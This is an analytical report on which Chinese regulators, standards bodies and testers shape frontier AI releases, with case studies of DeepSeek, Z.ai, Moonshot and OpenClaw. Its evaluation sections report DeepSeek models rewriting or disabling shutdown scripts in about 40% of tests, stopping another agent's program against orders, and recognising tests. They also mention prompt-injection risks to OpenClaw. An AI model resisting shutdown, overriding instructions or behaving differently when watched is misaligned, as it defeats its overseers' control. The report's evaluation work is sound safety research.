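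Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the upcoming WAIC would be an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home, with concrete commitments as one sign to look for. The association hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the alliance's pledges reappeared. The plenary showed that CnAISDA could bring companies and officials together, but the sixth promise had become so vague that there was little evidence the association could get new commitments from them. Singer and colleagues expect its real effect to come through its members, who gained political standing from the launch.

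### The laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing

The members that do test models use a wide range of tests. Some tests check for answers that China considers harmful to its image, and others check whether a model would advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most developed programme on frontier risk. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs WG9, TC260's working group on AI safety. He proposes a "45-degree law" under which safety should improve in proportion to capability, named after the diagonal line on a graph of one against the other. The laboratory's SafeWork projects include a platform for training safer reasoning models, a model trained on that platform to reason about safety, and research on mathematically verifying code that AI agents write. The model's developers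 claim that it developed "intrinsic" safety reasoning.

Beijing's work is spread over more institutions. The Beijing Academy runs the FlagEval test platform, whose safety category covers both political content and help with cyberattacks. The Beijing AI Safety Institute has built a tool for auditing the security of OpenClaw. Both help engineers find faults, but developers also need to know how bad a result must be before it changes a decision. The Shanghai laboratory has tried to define that threshold.

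#### Red lines and yellow lines

In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. For each area, the framework distinguishes between early warnings (yellow lines) and intolerable thresholds (red lines), which together create three zones:

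| Zone | When a model falls into it | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | It has crossed no line | Release it as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | It has crossed an early-warning line | Strengthen safeguards and control who can use it |
| Red | It has crossed an intolerable threshold | Suspend development, release or both |

The red zone goes beyond anything in the CAC's filing procedure because it can apply before a model reaches the public. In a technical report published with the framework, all 18 leading models tested fell in the green and yellow zones. That is moderately reassuring about mid-2025 models, but the result depends on where the laboratory and Concordia set the boundaries between zones, and they also helped to run the tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an update from February, adds practical advice on reducing the risks.

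Nobody can hold a company to these lines. The laboratory could apply them to its own models, and other developers could adopt them voluntarily.

### Concordia AI's monitoring and the tests that developers pay for

Concordia also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which combines benchmark tests, deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, and data analysis. It gives each model a Risk Index in four areas. Its results have grown more worrying:

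| Report | Main finding |
|---|---|
| First report, late 2025 | Over a year, the highest index reached so far rose 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control |
| First quarter of 2026, published 29 May | Safeguards against misuse improved, while safety against loss of control stagnated |
| Update of 12 August 2026 | Risk indices rose severalfold, and several models crossed a key threshold |

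The percentages in the first report come from the riskiest model so far in each area, so a single careless release can raise them even while most models get safer. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* also reports that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout, while the risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell. The organisation that produced these ratings is Chinese, so by rating American models as safer it is at least not favouring its own country's industry.

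The August jump, which Concordia AI announced in a headline, needs more caution because Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform less than four weeks earlier, on 19 July. Models did improve quickly in 2026, but part of the increase may come from the change in method if the new version uses harder tests or a different scale.

#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to evaluate the August version of its V4 Pro model, and Concordia published the results in November 2026 as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). According to the report, the two agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings. Concordia designed the tests and ran them through DeepSeek's API, without access to the model's internals. It tested the model with and without additional guardrails and compared it with the April version of V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3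 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Area | What Concordia found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | The model helps users find and exploit vulnerabilities but cannot complete an attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | It beats human baselines on some tests and may make laboratory troubleshooting easier |
| Chemistry | It knows a good deal, but less than the strongest model tested |
| Manipulation | Its attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, though clearly less often than the other models |
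| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy or improve itself, but it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the leading models in all five areas. Its weak resistance to attack was a bigger problem. When testers adapted their attacks to its defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the area, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. An open-weight model with modest abilities may therefore be riskier in use than a more capable one behind a well-guarded API.

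A second group, Fangcun AI, got a similar result on shutdown from another DeepSeek model. The Beijing company, whose core members come from Tsinghua, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash in October. It took no money from DeepSeek and used the public API, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. In a longer task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite orders not to interfere.

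Two testers both got about 40%, which makes a fluke only slightly less likely. Both noticed that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia found this especially in its shutdown tests and advises interpreting those results with care. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or play along with what looks like a staged story, so it is hard to say whether 40% is too high or too low.

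Concordia helped write the Shanghai framework, belongs to WG9, evaluates models for developers and publishes the newsletter that outsiders rely on for much of what they know about Chinese AI safety. If it hopes for more commissions from developers, it has a reason to be lenient, although the 40% figure is unflattering to DeepSeek.

### Can any of these bodies delay a release?

None of these organizations can order a developer to delay a release. CAICT can withhold a certificate, the AIIA can ask for a commitment, and Concordia can publish poor evaluation results, though these usually come late. V4 Pro had been out for about three months when Concordia's evaluation appeared, so the findings could be used to warn users and improve the next version but could not affect that release.

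Z.ai came closest to a delay with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced the model in August 2026 before publishing its weights, and acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model afterwards. In September it worked with Concordia on the risks of its open-weight models, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, which draws on the South China Morning Post. Z.ai evidently saw a reason to release the model in stages, but it chose the stages itself, and neither article suggests that a bad result from Concordia would have stopped it from publishing the weights.

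Some Chinese scholars want China to create the missing authority. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University propose a permanent centre, with members from industry, safety research and government, to assess open models by common standards. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes letting the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of an extremely dangerous system. If China adopted both proposals, the State Council could act on the centre's assessments.

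Until then, the case for these bodies' influence rests on reputation, sales and personal connections. The evidence that reputation matters has grown stronger in 2026. DeepSeek apparently stayed out of the July 2025 pledges, yet it later paid for a test that it could not veto. Tencent had Fangcun and Alice, an Israeli-American start-up, review its Hy4 model. Metro Libre describes such arrangements as increasingly common. Companies presumably want customers, perhaps especially foreign ones, to trust their models, and a published evaluation by a named outsider gives customers more reason to do so than a company's promise.

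Officials seem willing to tolerate this kind of publicity. After Fangcun published its criticisms of DeepSeek, the state newspaper Global Times interviewed the firm's leaders respectfully in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. This is weak evidence, because the article also stressed how much DeepSeek had improved, and Fangcun's chief executive said in it that the problems were common to the whole industry. Officials might be less tolerant of a test that found a national champion's model too dangerous to release.

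If buyers required particular certificates, sales could give developers a stronger incentive than reputation. For example, if a state bank refused any model without a CAICT certificate on loss of control, developers would have a financial reason to pass the test before launch. This is still hypothetical. CAICT would first have to offer such a certificate, and a good score on hallucination or smartphone security is no substitute for one.

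Personal connections are the most promising route because they lead to people who write rules. Four people from CAICT, the AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security wrote CAICT's 2025 governance report. Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair of WG9 under Zhou Bowen, so CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory can both bring tests they have already tried on real models to the group that writes national standards. If the CAC then asked for the results in a filing, a voluntary test could delay a launch. Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes China's emerging approach as mixing developers' duties, standards, security assessments and outside testing, which leaves room for such a step. WG9's published priorities for 2026 do not mention the Shanghai red lines.

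## Who has influence at each stage of a frontier model's life

A developer deals with different authorities as a model moves from training to public use, so the relative influence of regulators and standards bodies depends on the stage. The CAC is most powerful just before a service opens to the Chinese public. By then the developer has chosen the training data and perhaps let its own staff use the model. It can also apparently publish the weights without the CAC's clearance.

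### The six stages compared

The table covers only frontier risks, as of November 2026. "Empty" means there is no public evidence of anyone in the role, and each confidence rating applies to its whole row.

| Stage | Who can stop the developer | Who writes a frontier-risk test | Who runs it | Who only advises | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The company's own ethics committee, for some projects | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (voluntary) | The developer, if it chooses | TC260, CAICT | Medium |
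| Internal use | Empty for the model itself; the police can act on poor network security | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (voluntary) | The developer, if it chooses | TC260 | Low |
| Testing before release | Empty until the developer applies for a filing | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and CAICT (voluntary) | The developer, or testers it invites | TC260, AIIA | Medium |
| Public service in China | CAC | Empty; TC260's test covers content | Empty; the company runs the content test | CAICT, AIIA | High |
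| Open-weight release | Commerce and science ministries, under draft rules | Empty | Concordia AI and foreign governments, mostly after release | TC260 | Medium |
| Response to an incident | CAC, for a public service; empty for copies of published weights | Empty | Empty | MIIT's vulnerability database, CNCERT, state security, TC260 | Medium |

The first three columns after the stage cover three of the six signs of influence: power to block, authorship of the tests and technical skill. The advisers have reach among developers or a record of attention to frontier risk, but they cannot make anyone act. Access to top leaders has no column because it doesn't depend on the stage.

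No row lists a body that can stop the developer and also has a frontier-risk test the developer must pass. The CAC has the clearest power to stop a developer, but its test covers content, and the best-developed thresholds are voluntary.

**Training.** A shortage of chips probably constrains training more than any Chinese regulator does. Writers for Lawfare found that almost every AI researcher they met in China complained of a lack of advanced computing power, which the writers attribute to American export controls. They also want Washington to strengthen those controls, so the complaint suits their argument. The shortage slows developers down but doesn't make them test for anything. Within China, the closest thing to a check on training is the ethics review that certain projects need. Concordia AI reports that CAICT may set up a service centre for these reviews, which could give company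 committees some outside expertise.

**Internal use.** The police ministry's Cybersecurity Protection Bureau regulates the security of company networks through a system of graded protection, according to Asia Society. An inspector could presumably object if a laboratory left its servers exposed. But these rules are designed to keep intruders out and may do little to contain a model that tries to escape. TC260's July 2026 guidelines for organisations that use agents are more relevant to that problem, but a laboratory can ignore them. Confidence in this row is low because internal use leaves little public record, and officials could be making informal requests that outsiders never hear about.

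**Testing before release.** In June 2026 the United States adopted a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a highly capable model before release, for classified tests of its cyber skills. Asia Society, which describes the scheme, finds that China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. American developers can refuse too, so the difference is more about whether the government has a tester in place than whether testing is compulsory.

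**Open-weight release.** A procedure for releasing open weights seems to be taking shape. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) quotes a 22 October post from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new export registration and "the procedures for open-sourcing and authorising overseas use". The commerce ministry had announced the controls only six days earlier, which left little time for a serious safety test. The account has an interest in reassuring foreign customers, and The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* reports that neither company immediately replied to questions.

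The commerce ministry might not make the final decision on a controversial release. Asia Society notes that the NDRC can step in above the ministry in sensitive cases, as it did when Meta tried to buy Manus.

**Response to an incident.** The CAC can suspend a public service, but nobody can recall published weights. TC260's emergency guidelines for generative AI mention frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China. Access to leaders may matter most at this stage. Asia Society expects the CAC's threat assessments to reach top leaders quickly because Cai Qi oversees the cyberspace system. After a serious incident, the leadership could order measures that no agency has written authority to take, so the table row may understate what the state would do.

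### GLM-5.3: a developer delays its own weights

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training its earlier model, GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company rewarded the model for finding software flaws, but that the model also became much better at exploiting them, which the company had not intended. On ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, its score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The leading closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.0% and 76.5%.

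This is a problem for any check before training. An ethics committee that read Z.ai's plan would have learned that the company wanted to find vulnerabilities, which sounds defensive, but it could not have known how far the model's skill at attacking would grow.

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners got access in controlled environments, Axios reports. Customers could also use the model through Z.ai's subscriptions and API, so the delay applied only to the weights. Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, before the larger model's weights were due.

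#### What Z.ai tested

Z.ai measured the model's cyber skills on two benchmarks, ExploitBench and CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm known flaws. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above every other model in the comparison. Z.ai also worked with Chinese security teams to test its models on real software, and reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to SemiAnalysis. The severity figures, which all come from Z.ai, need some caution because SemiAnalysis describes 1,097 of the vulnerabilities as medium-to-high in severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high.

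The two weeks were for Z.ai's three safeguards: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with downloaded weights, so two more weeks could improve the hosted service a good deal but the downloaded model much less.

Neither Axios nor *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives a result that would have made Z.ai keep the weights private. Before it had finished testing, the company also announced that the delay would last two weeks. The delay therefore looks more like preparation for a release it had already decided on than a test the model could fail.

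By mid-September the weights were public and the US government's testing centre had assessed them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge the safeguards weak, though they work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer.

#### Whether anyone required the delay

Z.ai announced the delay as its own decision, and neither account of the launch mentions a regulator or a standard. No published rule seems to have required it. The CAC's filing apparently does not cover weights, TC260 had no standard for a model's skill at cyberattack, and the draft export controls came two months later. An AI governance researcher at Concordia AI knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*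 (2026).

An informal request is harder to rule out. Officials had been discussing export limits with AI companies, including Z.ai, and RANE reports that the limits could have covered open-weight models. Z.ai may have wanted to show that it could be trusted to release weights before anyone stopped it. But if officials had ordered a review, they would probably not have let Z.ai announce its end date in advance. The public record supports high confidence only that no published rule required the delay, and medium confidence that Z.ai decided alone.

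Chinese authorities had more visible influence over Z.ai's removal of its public list of vulnerabilities than over the release of a model that can find more of them.

### Moonshot removes cyber data from training

Moonshot chose a different measure ten weeks later. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It said it had removed cyber-related data from the training material and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, while keeping general coding skills. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

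The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro succeeded on 81.0% of the company's internal test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the curbs. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. The curbed model still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability without reversing it. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

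Unlike a filter, a gap in training remains when somebody downloads the weights, but it may not be permanent. Z.ai more than doubled its score on ExploitBench by training an existing model further, and a skilled group with enough computing power might add some of what Moonshot left out.

Moonshot said it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative, because if another company publishes a more dangerous model, Moonshot can publish one as dangerous and still meet this aim. Kimi K3, released in July, was also well short of that frontier. American and British government testers found that it did not manage to run code of its own choosing on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on about 20 on average.

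The draft export controls had appeared eight days earlier. They would ban certain malicious-code technology and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities, so Moonshot had a reason to make its model look safe. But the company must have made the decision to filter the data before it trained the model, and it presumably trained the unfiltered version for comparison at around the same time. The published draft therefore came too late to cause that decision, although Moonshot may have heard about the summer's talks earlier.

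Z.ai and Moonshot are subject to the same regulators and standards, yet one delayed releasing its weights and the other changed its training data. If officials had given both companies the same instruction, the companies would probably have taken more similar measures. The difference is moderate evidence that each company made its own choice.

### OpenClaw: many warnings, little sign of compliance

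The OpenClaw case began with a product already in wide use, which people can run on their own computers or on rented cloud servers. As it spread through China in early 2026, several bodies reacted in turn, according to Concordia AI:

| Date in 2026 | Body | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | MIIT's National Vulnerability Database | Warned of "relatively high security risks" in certain versions |
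| Mid-March | CNCERT | Warned of hidden instructions in web pages that make the agent leak data, misread requests, malicious plug-ins and known flaws |
| A week later | Ministry of State Security | Published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which also warned that the agent could spread misinformation |
| By early April | TC260 | Released a draft guide covering installation, settings, use, removal and the choice of cloud service |
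| By early April | AIIA | Collected good practice from cloud providers and tested their security |

The warnings reached the public. A topic about the state security ministry's manual got more than a million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a report on CNCERT's warning over 100,000 times. CNCERT then wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. But wide readership isn't evidence that any company changed a product.

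MIIT's database could have had the earliest effect, since it named specific versions that companies could replace. The published account records no company replacing one. Cybersecurity firms issued their own advice on safe installation. The warnings may have encouraged them, but firms that sell security also benefit from public alarm.

The AIIA's work involved companies most directly. It focused on cloud providers, which makes sense because a few providers can set safer defaults for many customers, whereas no agency can inspect every home computer. Its tests could have led providers to close gaps, but Concordia AI gives no results comparing providers before and after the tests. TC260's guide organised the advice into steps and was still a draft, so it is the least likely of the five to have changed anything by then.

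The best-documented change came from researchers at CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University, who disclosed a flaw in OpenClaw and supplied a patch. The patch made the software safer for anyone who installed it, whatever they thought of the warnings.

There is no good evidence that any one of the five bodies changed what companies did. The AIIA's platform tests are the most plausible candidate, but confidence in this is low. Because all five bodies acted within about two months, even a clear change by a cloud provider would be difficult to trace to one of them.

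The warnings do not seem to have discouraged companies from making similar products. By September the CAC had recorded filings for phone products from Honor and Xiaomi with names similar to OpenClaw's. In July, by contrast, ByteDance and Alibaba took agent features offline shortly before the CAC's binding measures on human-like AI took effect. The two episodes involve different products and dangers, but companies seem to have reacted more strongly to a rule with penalties than to two months of advice.

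The warnings may have had a slower effect on standards. Concordia AI expected OpenClaw to accelerate work on agent security that had already begun, and China has since approved a project for a mandatory standard on agents. If that standard requires companies to add emergency controls, the advisers who issued the warnings in early 2026 will deserve some credit.

### Is the power to block decisive?

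This evidence could mean that regulators matter most because only they can block a developer. That conclusion holds only if nobody else can block a developer and if the power to block changes how developers handle frontier risks.

The first premise holds for public services, because the CAC, unlike TC260 and CAICT, can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. It does not hold for training or internal use, because a developer needs no regulator's clearance for either. The draft controls would give the commerce and science ministries a veto over open weights, although the commerce ministry has promised simplified licensing for open-source exports.

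Evidence from other kinds of risk supports the second premise well. Companies waited for the generative AI rules in 2023 and removed agent features in July 2026. For frontier risks, the CAC is not known to have delayed any model because of a dangerous ability. The clearest acts of restraint, by Z.ai and Moonshot, involved model weights, over which the CAC has little formal power.

The companies may plausibly have acted early because they feared a stricter rule, since both also run chatbots and need the CAC's goodwill. That would mean the agency has more influence than the formal limits of the filing suggest. But a wish to please foreign customers or concern about cyberattacks would also explain their behaviour.

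Regulators therefore matter most when a model is offered to the public as a service and when an incident involves such a service. This claim would be wrong if a leading chatbot stayed online for months without clearance and its maker faced no consequences. The claim would extend to open weights if regulators refused even one licence for a dangerous model, especially if the company obeyed rather than publishing a slightly smaller model.

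### Does the CAC now work through standards bodies?

The argument that standards bodies matter also has two premises: the CAC now works through them, and they write China's statements on frontier risks.

The first premise, which Geopolitechs put forward in 2025, is still largely right for frontier risks, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to. If the CAC works through TC260, much of TC260's influence belongs to the CAC, because developers follow the committee's requirements for generative AI mainly to get the CAC's clearance. In the Shapley example, too, the standards body got credit for what the two achieved together, but never more credit than the regulator.

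The second premise is right about lists of risks but mostly wrong about tests. TC260's framework covers weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, and version 2.0 also covers stages of a model's life that the filing does not. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures for stages from research to everyday use, including a way to return to an earlier version of a model during development. The framework sets no limits that a model must not cross. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote such limits. Neither is a standards body, although the laboratory's director chairs TC260's working group on AI safety.

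The companies' behaviour offers little support either. TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, which added a section on cyberattacks, after Z.ai's announcement but before Moonshot's. Moonshot could have drawn on it, but the reported explanation of the company's curbs doesn't mention the framework.

Standards bodies have the most influence at the public-service stage, specifically on what a company tests once the CAC has demanded an assessment. They may soon have as much influence on agents. They have little demonstrated influence on training, internal use or open-weight release.

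Two kinds of evidence would change this assessment. If the CAC took a frontier-risk test directly from the Shanghai laboratory and added it to the filing, standards bodies would look less necessary. If WG9 published a cyber test and developers ran it before releasing weights, without any regulator asking them to, the case for standards bodies would be much stronger, because they would be changing behaviour without relying on the CAC's power.

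### Do developers and growth policy outweigh both?

The third reading is that developers decide most things for themselves and the government lets them because it wants growth. The record of 2026 supports its first premise, that companies have made the important decisions on frontier risk. Z.ai set the length of its own delay, Moonshot chose which data to remove, and DeepSeek commissioned an outside test. AI Safety in China also reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department. All these decisions left the companies free to release their models.

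The second premise is that growth takes priority over safety when the two conflict. AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that Chinese policy, both at home and abroad, put frontier safety second to development and economic growth. Xi's remarks at the World AI Conference in July 2026 are consistent with that. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026).

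Open weights also serve Chinese diplomacy. At the same conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which promises to narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries. The Jamestown Foundation describes open-weight models as part of what China offers the developing world. A ban on publishing the best models would make that offer less attractive.

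Growth does not always take priority, however. The Wire China suggests that limits on open weights may now be necessary, and the October draft would ban some exports outright. Lawfare suggests that neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let everyone have powerful hacking tools once open models become good enough.

The third premise, that companies would have made the same choices without regulators or standards bodies, is the weakest. Z.ai acted during talks about export limits, and Moonshot acted after them. Commercial motives could have been enough, since both companies want foreign customers, and foreign governments test their models. An evaluation published by NIST, the American standards agency, had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. A company that expects such a report has a reason to improve its next model even if nobody in Beijing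 asks. We can't tell from the available evidence how much each of these pressures mattered.

Grouping developers with growth policy also hides the difference between developers' own decisions and the state's. The leadership sets growth policy, and bodies such as the NDRC and MIIT carry it out. If developers are free to publish weights because officials want Chinese models to spread, officials could end that freedom by changing their minds.

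With that qualification, this reading fits training, internal use, testing before release and open-weight release better than the other two. It does not fit public service, where even a popular company has to file.

Evidence that officials told Z.ai to delay releasing its weights would overturn much of this assessment, because the best example of a company's own restraint would become an example of state control. Evidence that officials had refused to let a leading company publish a dangerous model, despite the commercial cost, would also overturn much of it. Evidence about internal use would be the most valuable but is the least likely to appear, because outsiders might never learn that a laboratory had stopped using its own best model because a Chinese authority objected.

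## What the maps are used for, and where they mislead

Diplomats, test laboratories, company lawyers and investors need different things from a map of China's AI institutions. A diplomat needs to know who can speak for the government, and that may not be the body that changes what developers do.

### Choosing counterparts for talks

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China and the United States agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Sheehan drew his charts in response and recommended a Chinese counterpart for each topic. The last column shows what the same body did at the previous talks, in Geneva in May 2024.

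| Topic | Sheehan's choice for 2026 | Role in Geneva, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing and standards for frontier models | CAC and the bodies under it | CAC attended |
| AI policy as a whole | NDRC | Attended |
| Where AI science is heading, and its long-term effects | Science ministry | Attended |
| Industrial uses and industry standards | MIIT | Attended |
| International governance | Foreign ministry and the Party's foreign affairs commission | The ministry led and the commission attended |

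Every body Sheehan recommended therefore took part in the 2024 Geneva talks. (For the American side he listed the National Security Council and the State and Commerce departments, but wasn't certain the list was complete.) His advice differs from the 2024 arrangement mainly in who should lead. The foreign ministry led those talks through its department for North America and Oceania. For 2026, Sheehan suggested the NDRC, because it reportedly coordinates AI policy and has strong ties to Vice Premier He Lifeng. If the foreign ministry led again, he expected it to use its arms control department, which now coordinates the ministry's work on AI.

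He also noticed that, across the whole list, the people best placed to engage with Americans often lack power in the Chinese system, while those with power often lack the experience or the wish to engage. The CAC is his main example of the second group. It dealt with American technology companies in the early 2010s and still hosts an international internet conference, but as far as he knows it has little experience of discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. He would let it lead a working group on testing but not the delegation.

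#### What happened in 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that AI talks with China could start within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. They started about four months later. On 24 September, a commerce ministry spokesperson said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng and Bessent co-chaired it, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

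Sheehan had named He Lifeng as Bessent's most logical counterpart, so he was right about who would lead the Chinese delegation. That was fairly easy to predict, since the two men already negotiated on trade. His forecast about the agencies below them was harder to make, and the published accounts don't list the rest of the Chinese delegation. He had mentioned the commerce ministry only briefly, for its role in export controls, but it announced the talks and three weeks later proposed the controls that cover open-weight models.

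Xi and Trump then met in Washington and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a 10 November speech in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), similarly argues that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Sheehan lists this subject under the CAC. If the talks stay with the trade negotiators, someone will have to bring in the CAC or its technical bodies.

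United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Public reporting up to early December does not confirm that it took place.

### Finding partners for technical work

Safety institutes in other countries were the intended users of the 2024 review from IAPS, which recommended five Chinese partners, each for particular subjects:

- CAICT for evaluations, which it runs on a platform called Fangsheng
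- the Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation
- TC260 for standards
- Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance for international cooperation
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also for cooperation, partly because it helps to run a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists

The review is most useful when it looks at particular people and projects within an institution. TC260 covers so many technologies that IAPS advises contacting only the individuals who have worked on AI safety standards. For the Shanghai laboratory, the review identifies SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions covering manipulation and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A foreign tester could learn more from a benchmark like this than from a general meeting with the laboratory's management.

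A recommendation doesn't show that anybody acted on it. The best-documented foreign participation in Chinese AI safety standards comes from companies such as Microsoft and Siemens, whose Chinese subsidiaries belong to TC260's working group, WG9. They sell products in China, so they would probably have found the group without a map.

### Forecasting rules

Somebody who wants to know what China will regulate next can watch the body that drafts the rules. Sheehan and Singer did this with the second version of TC260's framework, with mixed results. Watching for published drafts gives less notice but is more reliable, because officials have by then decided to act. The notice varies a great deal:

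| Measure | First public draft of that measure | In force | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standard on generative AI safety | May 2024 | 1 November 2025 | About 17 months |
| CAC measures on human-like AI | December 2025 | 15 July 2026 | About 7 months |
| Registration of exports of listed technology | 16 October 2026 | 16 October 2026 | None |

The third row shows the risk of watching only the agencies that usually write AI rules. A forecaster who followed the CAC and TC260 closely would have expected the first two measures but been surprised by the third, which came from the commerce and science ministries. Press reports of closed meetings with AI companies in July did give some warning of export limits. When an agency has seldom used a power on AI, news of who is meeting whom may be better evidence than the agency's past documents.

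A forecast can correctly predict what a rule will be about and still be wrong about what it will require. The December draft of the measures on human-like AI required a person to take over in an emergency, but the final version dropped that requirement. A company that built its product around the draft would have hired staff it did not need.

### Deciding what to read first

China has issued too many documents on AI for most readers to study them all. A map helps most if the reader starts with a planned action and asks who could interfere with it:

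| Reader | First document | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer opening a chatbot to the Chinese public | GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on generative AI safety | Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control |
| Developer of an AI companion | The CAC's 2026 measures on human-like AI | The mandatory standard that will add the detail |
| Developer publishing weights | The commerce ministry's Announcement 48 and its published answers | Any safety test |
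| Investor in a company that serves the Chinese public | The CAC's list of completed filings | Whether the state would allow a foreign takeover |
| Foreign regulator worried about frontier risk | TC260's framework, version 3.0 | How any particular model behaves |

An investor planning to sell to a foreign buyer should read the investment and export rules before the AI rules, because a security review, not a chatbot rule, undid Meta's purchase of Manus.

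A foreign regulator should also move quickly from the framework to test results. The framework mentions models that resist shutdown but names none, whereas Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro gives a rate for one model under stated conditions. That rate is more useful for deciding whether to warn the public, though the framework helps in a conversation with Chinese officials.

### Where the maps go wrong

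#### Informal power

Formal charts are least useful for showing whom the leadership will trust with a particular task, which is what diplomats most need to know. According to Sheehan, a vice minister of finance, Liao Min, reportedly helped to set up the 2026 dialogue, although his ministry has little direct involvement in AI policy. He would not belong on a chart of AI regulators. He Lifeng chaired the first talks, but he would appear on such a chart only through his connection with the NDRC.

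Adding what insiders say can help, but a private remark repeated in several articles can look like independent confirmation. Mapmakers can reduce this risk by drawing links based on insider accounts differently from published ones and recording who first reported them.

#### Foreign categories

China's AI safety network, CnAISDA, is easy to mistake for a testing agency because the idea of an AI safety institute came from abroad. In 2024 the United States was preparing the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. Sheehan writes that people working on international AI policy told China it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Parts of the bureaucracy competed to control the new body, and the government eventually settled on an association of existing organisations. CnAISDA met a diplomatic need, which helps explain why it doesn't have the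 British institute's job of testing models.

Someone who treats CnAISDA as the Chinese equivalent of a foreign agency might ask it for test results that only its members have, or might conclude that China does no testing because CnAISDA does none. Readers can avoid both mistakes if the map lists who does each task before it lists which foreign agency each institution resembles.

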